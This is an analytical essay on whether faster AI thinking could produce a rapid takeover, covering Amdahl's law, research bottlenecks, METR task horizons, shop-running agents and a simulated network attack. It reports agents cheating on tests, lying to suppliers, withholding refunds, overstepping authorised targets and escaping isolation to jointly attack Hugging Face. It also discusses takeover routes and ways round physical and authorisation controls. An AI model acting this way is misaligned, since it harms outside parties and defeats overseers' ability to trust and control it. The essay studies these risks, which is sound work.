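In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run on many processors at once. The same arithmetic applies to a project in which thinking gets faster and nothing else does. If thinking takes up a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

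1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If experiments take up half of a project's time, even a mind that thought instantly could only halve the project's length. The humans in *That Alien Message*, who think billions of times faster than their creators, could not shorten it any further.

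*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to an imaginary 36-month project, with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Nobody can shorten 3 of the laboratory months, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Thinking 100 times faster reduces the project to 12.2 months. If robots also do the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, including the 3 months of biological waiting.

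The split between thinking and experiments is realistic by Hebenstreit and colleagues' definitions. Eight senior researchers told them that thinking had taken 73% of the time in their projects. But Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except carrying out experiments as thinking, including ethics approval and the months a paper spends with a journal. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers generally spend about six hours on each round. An AI that was secretly developing a weapon would skip these stages. Experiments would then make up a larger share of its project, so faster thinking would shorten the project by a smaller factor. Seven of the eight researchers also thought that a 25-fold acceleration of laboratory work was too optimistic.

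Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI, mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's well-known counterpoint that people with more processors often take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. Similarly, an AI could plan a hundred other projects while waiting for one lab culture to grow.

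The law's more important omission is that a better thinker may need fewer experiments. If it needs only one in *m* of them, the formula becomes

1 / ((1 − s)/m + s/k)

Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only about 2. If better thinking also eliminates four out of five experiments, the factor rises to about 10. The quality of thinking can therefore matter much more than its speed, depending on how many experiments a better thinker could avoid.

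### A model of choosing experiments

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, offers a way to estimate this. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines an agent that tests hypotheses one at a time. A fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would lead to progress. The agent's intelligence is β, the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and it still succeeds with probability *r*. The chance that its next test leads to progress is therefore

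π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

The intelligence multiplier, meaning how many times sooner a more intelligent agent gets a result than a less intelligent one, is the ratio of two such terms:

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

Luuk's main comparison is between an agent with β = 0.9, which he calls superintelligent, and a "regular" one with β = 0.1.

| Fraction of hypotheses that lead to progress | Tests per success, β = 0.1 | Tests per success, β = 0.9 | Multiplier |
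|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Close to zero | 10 | 1.1 | 9 |

Choosing hypotheses better can add little when half of them work, because guessing already succeeds half the time. As the share that work falls toward zero, guessing almost always fails, and the multiplier from better choosing approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Luuk then simulated longer searches in which the agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and the value of each hypothesis depends on what the agent has already adopted. A digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two scenarios, ten important steps also need authorisation, which makes them 20 times slower in the digital case and 5 times slower in the physical one. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that each agent took to make all the progress it could.

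| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge exists, no added dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge exists, many dead ends | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital research from little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical research from little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

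Even a perfect chooser, with β = 1, needed 902 units of time in the physical case and 9.4 in the digital one. Most of that gap comes from the assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones.

Luuk concludes that stories of a very fast takeover require both a large multiplier and a short total time, which are hard to get together. If the remaining research is easy, it goes quickly, but a less intelligent agent can do it nearly as fast. Superintelligence helps a great deal with hard research, but each of the necessary tests in the physical world is slow.

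The dilemma counts against a takeover within days, but much less against a decisive lead. If each physical test takes a month, the superintelligent agent finishes in about ten months and the regular one in more than seven years. Slow experiments give people ten months to notice what the AI is doing and stop it, but they don't help a rival trying to develop the same technology first.

The same is true of authorisation. In the digital scenario it cuts the multiplier from 8.6 to 2.8, and Luuk emphasises that it slows the superintelligent agent by a larger factor than the weaker one. But the weaker agent also has to wait for approval, so the gap between their finishing times grows from about 80 units to 95. Authorisation protects people mainly because someone can refuse it, or because people don't need it for their own defence.

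### How much the ceiling of nine means

The multiplier in Luuk's main comparison can't exceed 9 because he gives the regular agent a β of 0.1, a value he assumes rather than measures from real scientists. When he lowers it to 0.009, the ceiling rises to 100 and the simulated multiplier reaches 55. At 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000 and the simulated multiplier reaches 82. He also finds that a perfect chooser is only 2% to 12% faster than one with β = 0.9. He takes this as a sign that more intelligence would add little, but the gap is small mostly because 0.9 is already close to 1.

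The limit is more useful stated without β. If a tenth of today's tests succeed, choosing tests perfectly would make the work at most ten times faster, because every test would then succeed. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so choosing perfectly at that stage would save about nine trials in ten. In early screening, chemists may try thousands of compounds to find one worth pursuing. Perfect choice would avoid almost all of those tests, but they are much cheaper and quicker than human trials.

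In self-driving laboratories, software selects experiments and machines carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of these laboratories, found that the software reached a given result a median of six times faster than a reference strategy. The advantage tended to grow with the number of quantities that researchers could vary. The median is within Luuk's range, but this software searches among options that people have defined and doesn't propose new kinds of material.

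Luuk's agents can't do that either. In his model, the number of successful tests a goal requires is a property of the problem, and no agent can reduce it. Real inventors sometimes do so by changing the approach. In the early 1950s, engineers could have spent years testing better iron lungs for polio patients, but a vaccine soon made most of that work unnecessary. (The vaccine itself needed a trial with more than a million children.)

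The model also fixes how long each test takes, which Luuk calls its "strongest structural commitment". He argues that a faster method is itself a hypothesis that needs testing, though he accepts that later tests could then be much quicker. Whether developing one saves time overall depends on how many tests remain. Suppose an AI spends a year developing a method that cuts each test from a month to a day. With 10 tests left, the work would take slightly over 12 months instead of 10, but with 100 left, it would take about 15 months instead of more than 8 years. Luuk's agents confirm only about ten hypotheses per run, so they would have had little reason to improve their methods even if he had let them.

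The model is therefore good evidence that choosing experiments well isn't enough to make slow research instant, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much an AI could gain by redesigning the research.

### Software, novices and proteins

Software development shows how a large gain in one stage can shrink by the end of a project. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The combined effect of three generations of tools was as follows:

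| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Across four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. A 30% increase in releases is about what Amdahl's law predicts if writing code used to take a little under a quarter of the working time and now takes almost none. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the continued need for people to review the code and manage the releases.

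The bottleneck in this case is human attention rather than experiments. An AI acting for itself wouldn't wait for a colleague to approve its code, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how fast it could write tools for its own use. It would still have to find out whether the tools worked.

In a laboratory, knowing what to do may not be enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use leading language models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759).

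The models seemed to help with parts of the work. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner than people who didn't. Across all tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment.

So few people finished the trial that it can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, and the models it used are more than a year old. It also tested advice given to beginners, whereas an AI with money could hire experienced technicians or use robots. The result counts against the idea that good written answers remove the practical difficulties of laboratory work, but it doesn't show how many experiments a superintelligence would need.

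Protein-structure prediction is the best example of computation replacing experiments. Researchers used to spend months or years determining the shape of one difficult protein, for instance by growing crystals of it and measuring how the crystals scattered X-rays. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes nearly as accurately as experiments could, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

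AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, and it has been used to predict more than a thousand times as many. An AI might learn as much from old experiments wherever people have collected large, consistent datasets on the same kind of question.

Solving one stage doesn't shorten the others. A chemist who knows a protein's shape still has to find a molecule that binds to it, and doctors then have to test whether the molecule helps patients. These trials still take years, as they did before AlphaFold 2.

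### Whether computing power limits AI research

AI research looks like the easiest field for an AI to accelerate, because its experiments run on computers. But some of these experiments need a great deal of computing power. If a thousand times more thinking would produce little progress without more computing power, an AI could not improve itself quickly through better software alone.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from speeding up, however much thinking there is. At 0, thinking and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

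Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally at first, and that thinking then increases 1,000-fold while experiments stay the same. In the standard formula, research output increases by the following amounts.

| σ | Increase in research output | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330-fold | Whitfill and Wu's first estimate |
| 1 | 32-fold | The form of Forethought's model |
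| 0.5 | 2-fold | Equivalent to Amdahl's law |
| 0.25 | 1.26-fold | Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software |
| 0 | None | Close to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate |

Forethought gives thinking a weight of 0.7, which raises the 32-fold increase to 126-fold. The weight comes from labour's share of American research spending. But labour includes people who run experiments, and Forethought acknowledges that thinking and human labour are not the same. Its formula also implies that enough thinking could produce any amount of research with a single laboratory.

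Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace researchers with computing power, they should use much more computing power per researcher when wages rise relative to its price. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ from

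ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is computing power for research, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of computing power. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per person. This produced an estimate of 2.58, which means that thinking and computing power can replace each other well.

Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Because those models have grown so fast, each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

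The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is better. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

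They also work out what each answer implies for self-improvement. Let A be the quality of AI algorithms and F the research input from thinking and computing power together. Then

dA/dt = θ A^φ F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on F, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if φ were above 1. In that case, each discovery would make the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans would eventually cause an explosion too, and Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ be above 1, which they consider possible.

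More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call the evidence on computing power "mixed". They think much depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in very large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and an AI might learn to do this better, which would be another way for thinking to replace experiments. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model without starting again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over the thinking in AI research but deliberately leaves out experimental computing power, so it can't show whether that would be the bottleneck.

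### Ways round slow experiments

An AI could run many experiments at once. Luuk replies that this produces more results but often does not make any one of them arrive sooner. If each of five tests takes a month and depends on the previous result, a thousand laboratories would seem to need the same five months as one.

An AI could sometimes save time by running every experiment that might be needed at once, instead of waiting for each result to choose the next. With five yes-or-no tests in a row, each taking a month, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible experiments. Running them all together would take one month instead of five. Twenty tests in a row would require about a million experiments. The method also fails when an experiment needs the physical product of the previous one, as when a chemist must make a compound before altering it.

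Clever design can save more time at much lower cost. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds works and that each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average. An AI could instead give each compound a ten-digit binary number and test ten mixtures at once. The first mixture would contain every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Only mixtures containing the working compound would work, so after one week the results would reveal each digit of its number. Luuk's model leaves out this kind of gain because each of its tests covers only one hypothesis. In practice, compounds in a mixture can interfere with one another, and some experiments can't be combined at all.

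Automated laboratories already make some work much faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a person. The speedup is often smaller for a whole project. Automation shortened one protein-engineering project from 6–12 months to 6 months, and shipping delays were part of the reason it didn't save more time. The researchers thought the project could take only a week or two if the system ran continuously.

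Automation doesn't make cells and animals grow faster, which was Kelly's point against "thinkism". An AI working against people would also have to obtain laboratories. Luuk notes that large-scale parallel research requires a lot of permission and resources, so an AI that could do it openly would already have considerable power.

Simulation can replace experiments when scientists know the relevant laws well enough and can check the results. The United States has not carried out a full nuclear test since 1992. It maintains its weapons partly through computer simulation, which scientists can compare with data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Simulation is most reliable for designs close to those already tested. A decisive new technology would probably go well beyond them.

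The existing literature may also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that poor blood flow contributes to Raynaud's syndrome, which causes painfully cold fingers. Swanson suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil, and a few years later a small trial found that it helped some patients. An AI that could read everything might make many such connections, and Amodei's more optimistic forecast for biology is consistent with this.

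Luuk answers that reasoning produces knowledge only after an experiment confirms it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012. His claim is partly true by definition, because he defines knowledge as hypotheses that have passed a test. An agent can act on a hypothesis before then. If it is 80% confident in a design and failure would do little harm, it can build the device and see whether it works. It needs much more confidence if failure would expose the agent itself.

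Slow physical work can also hold back defenders more than attackers, so it would not always favour the side trying to prevent a takeover. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

### Purely digital routes

Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest for plans that an agent can carry out entirely on computers, such as breaking into networks or manipulating financial systems. In his digital scenario, a superintelligent agent gets a large multiplier and also finishes quickly, because each test takes little time.

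Software is unusually easy to experiment on. An AI looking for flaws in a widely used program can install its own copy and try a million attacks without touching anyone else's computer, restoring the program whenever an attack crashes it. It may then need only one attempt against a real target.

However, the AI can't copy everything. A bank's network, for example, includes settings, passwords and staff habits that outsiders don't know. To learn them, the AI has to probe the real network, and each probe gives the defenders a chance to notice. Luuk therefore limits the exception to digital systems without long testing delays, independent approval or active defences.

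Luuk recommends restoring a physical delay wherever a digital command could do great harm. An operator might have to turn a key before a dam opens its floodgates, or two people might have to confirm a large transfer through separate channels. Such measures could work even against an AI that is good at hacking, provided that the floodgates can't be opened without the key and the people who hold it aren't deceived. Critics who think that every complex system has a fatal flaw expect a superintelligence to find a way around these measures. Luuk replies that this depends on the particular system, because the flaw must exist, the AI must have enough information and access to exploit it, and it must act before the defenders respond.

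Even without such barriers, digital steps alone may not be enough for an AI to gain a decisive advantage. It could take over a company's computers in an afternoon and still need months to build a factory. By Amdahl's law, the faster it completes the digital steps, the larger the share of the total time the physical steps take up. It could avoid most of that delay by capturing existing factories, if their workers kept coming in or robots could replace them.

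## How well AI agents carry out long plans so far

Fast digital steps help an AI only if it can complete many of them in a row without going wrong. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can do this. These agents are language models that work through a task over many steps, with tools to run programs and use the web. Most of the evidence comes from software tasks that a person could finish within a day or two, with less from shops, simulated computer networks and one real attack.

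### Measuring the task time horizon

The task time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
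2. It runs an AI agent on each task six times, and a program scores most of the results automatically.
3. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The people METR timed also lacked background knowledge of each task, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a new contractor rather than by an experienced employee.

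*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) give METR's estimates for successive models.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
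| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It may have doubled every four months in 2024.

The recent figures are much less certain than the older ones. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured how long humans take on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A METR researcher quoted by Lee calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

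In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

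METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR considers neither end of the resulting range of estimates a reliable measure of ability. The cheating is still informative because the agent, like the pinball player who opens the machine and changes the score, found a way around the task.

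In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

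### A constant rate of failure

It is tempting to extend these figures to much longer plans. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do so. Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more of them. If the risk of failure is the same for every hour of human work, then

success = 2^(−t/h)

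and h is the agent's half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. The twenty-step plan with no retries follows the same rule.

For Mythos Preview, taking h as 16 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of

16 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 5.2 hours

The measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is shorter than Ord's rule predicts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) puts it at 4 hours. This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, while Ord's rule predicts about three times. The agent fails on short tasks more often than the rule implies, and it should do better on long ones. METR's curve passes through both of the figures for Mythos Preview if β = 1, and its predictions then differ widely from those of Ord's rule.

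| Length of task for a human | Constant rate of failure | METR's curve with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 18% | 29% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 0.1% | 9% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | Practically zero | 0.8% |

For a task that takes a month, one formula gives a chance of success about ninety times as high as the other. Almost no data exist for tasks this long, so the difference comes from the choice of formula. The estimates in both columns may be too low, because 16 hours is only a lower bound on the horizon.

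Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes him as concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This would matter for long plans, because an agent that got through the first week without failing would be less likely to fail in the second.

But Zhao shows that a horizon curve can't establish this. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant within each task, with a half-life of 4 hours for half of all tasks and 64 hours for the rest. The agent would succeed at about 45% of 16-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks. So it would seem that 55% of attempts fail in the first 16 hours, but only 21% of the remaining attempts fail in the next 16. The failure rate appears to drop only because most attempts at the harder tasks have failed by then, leaving mainly attempts at the easier ones.

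Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show whether an agent's successes cluster on particular tasks. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no good evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's older set of tasks, it seemed to rise. That result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and with the newer set it depends on how METR obtained the human times. The same pattern could also appear because human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

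### What retries could add

Both rules apply to a single attempt, but an agent could check its work along the way. Suppose it divides 160 hours of work into ten 16-hour parts, has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a part, notices every failure and can try each part up to five times. The chance that all five attempts at a part fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The chance of completing all ten parts is 0.969^10, or about 73%, compared with 0.1% for a single attempt under the constant-rate rule.

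As in the twenty-step example, retries help less when failures share a cause, and METR's results suggest that failures often do. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each have a 50% success rate, three attempts raise its chance of succeeding at least once on a random task from 50% to about 63%. If every task had a 50% success rate and attempts were independent, three attempts would raise it to about 88%.

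Retries would also be riskier in a takeover than in METR's tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves other agents, as partners or competitors. Few require the AI to use a scarce resource efficiently, and very few penalize a single mistake. A conflict with people would have all three features.

The length of task that agents can complete also depends on the subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The horizons for screen tasks were growing at a similar rate, so the 2025 gap is weak evidence of what agents can do on screen now.

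### Research tasks inside AI companies

Agents do less well on the work that AI companies need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve for Mythos Preview predicts a success rate of about 84% on a three-hour task. Much of the gap between that and OpenAI's result could come from how people estimate task times. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR employs, so a three-hour task at OpenAI could take those newcomers thirty hours. The curve would then predict a success rate of only 35%, lower than OpenAI found.

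Naam points out that this explanation doesn't cover the tasks agents should find easy. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for vague or impossible assignments. METR's 4 hours is 15 to 27 times as long. Agents seem to fail fairly often even on quite short pieces of real work, so a plan with hundreds of such pieces would need someone or something to catch the errors.

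Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

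Agents nevertheless doubled their success on OpenAI's shorter tasks in seven months. Naam argues convincingly that agents' performance on real work lags far behind their benchmark results, but he doesn't show that the gap will last.

### Running a shop

Running a shop is more like carrying out a strategic plan than programming is, because a shopkeeper has to manage money, stock and other people over a long period. In 2025 the company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. No single decision is difficult, so the simulation tests whether the agent can keep making sensible ones for months of simulated time.

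In the first edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the same task. But in its worst run it sold nothing. In another run it wrongly believed a delivery had arrived, decided the business had failed, and tried to report the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The failures did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so forgetting alone doesn't explain them.

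Vending-Bench 2, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, adds suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 made part of its money by promising refunds that it did not pay and by lying to suppliers about offers from other suppliers. The agents had become steady enough to get through the year, but they made far less than the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make.

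Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a model run a real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold snacks and other goods to staff at Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop's assets fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. On 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, which it had no way of doing.

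In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models and better tools, and a second agent acted as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive helped less, since it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The agents also nearly agreed to an onion futures contract, which a 1958 American law forbids, before a staff member told them about the law.

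Another machine, in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, did much worse. Reporters set out to manipulate the agent, partly with a forged document from its board, and it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A few determined opponents easily manipulated an agent that could run a shop for cooperative customers, and a takeover plan would also face opponents. However, these models are at least several generations old, and developers have since had a strong commercial reason to make agents harder to fool.

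### A simulated network attack

Agents have come closest to completing a long hostile plan in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In its 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

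If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, 3 successes in 10 would imply a success rate of about 96% per step, and 6 in 10 about 98%. With so few attempts, the true completion rate for the earlier version could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Both rules in the earlier table predict a little over 40% for a 20-hour task, which is within that range, so the result is consistent with METR's horizon, as far as ten attempts can show.

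Nobody was defending the network, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, so they could try things until something worked. The results are fair evidence that an agent can carry out dozens of technical steps in sequence when it gets feedback, but the test left out the risk of exposure, which lowered the odds most in the twenty-step example.

### The attack on Hugging Face

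In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A METR investigation published in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Hundreds of these agents coordinated without people arranging it, though about 500 did not take part. This partly answers the reasonable question, raised by sceptics of the argument from numbers, of how so many copies would coordinate. But the agents were all taking the same test and had the same reason to cooperate, so the incident doesn't show that copies with different jobs would agree on a common goal.

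METR thought the main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. That is a narrow, short-term aim. Barak and Edelman expected AIs trained on short tasks to be safer than AIs with long-term goals. They may still be right about lasting control, but the incident shows that a short-term goal can be enough to motivate a large, illegal and coordinated operation against outsiders.

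The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. Because the attack was short and each attempt gave quick results, the agents did not need to plan months ahead. They also did not keep their actions hidden for long, although a week would be valuable to an AI that needed only to copy itself elsewhere.

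OpenAI says its researchers' work on safety grew faster after the incident. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is hard or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test itself, with one known failure in mind, and a model could pass it and still overstep in a situation it doesn't cover. But a failed first attempt would lead people to respond in ways like these, with more safety work and new tests, and an AI with a longer plan would have to survive that response.

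### Hours with feedback and years without it

These trials support the weak form of the predictability premise. Agents can now predict the results of their next few actions well enough to work through dozens of steps, correcting themselves on the way, at least where mistakes do little harm. The trials barely test the strong form. Even in Vending-Bench, which simulates a year, the agent gets new sales figures every day, so it can do well without knowing in January what will sell in December. The forecasting tournaments, in which AI has matched the best people over a few months, are better evidence about foresight, but they also cover far less time than the years that a secret plan might need.

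The evidence on whether thinking is the bottleneck is more limited, because most of the tests remove other bottlenecks in advance. METR gives its agents the files, tools and permissions they need and scores the result at once. Thinking is nearly the only thing that can run short, so a high score can't show that thinking is what holds back work in a laboratory or a ministry. The shops are a little more informative. Suppliers and customers limit what an agent can earn there, but better decisions account for most of the gap between $8,000 and $63,000. In Project Vend, simple rules closed much of a similar gap, which suggests that agents sometimes fall short for lack of discipline rather than intelligence.

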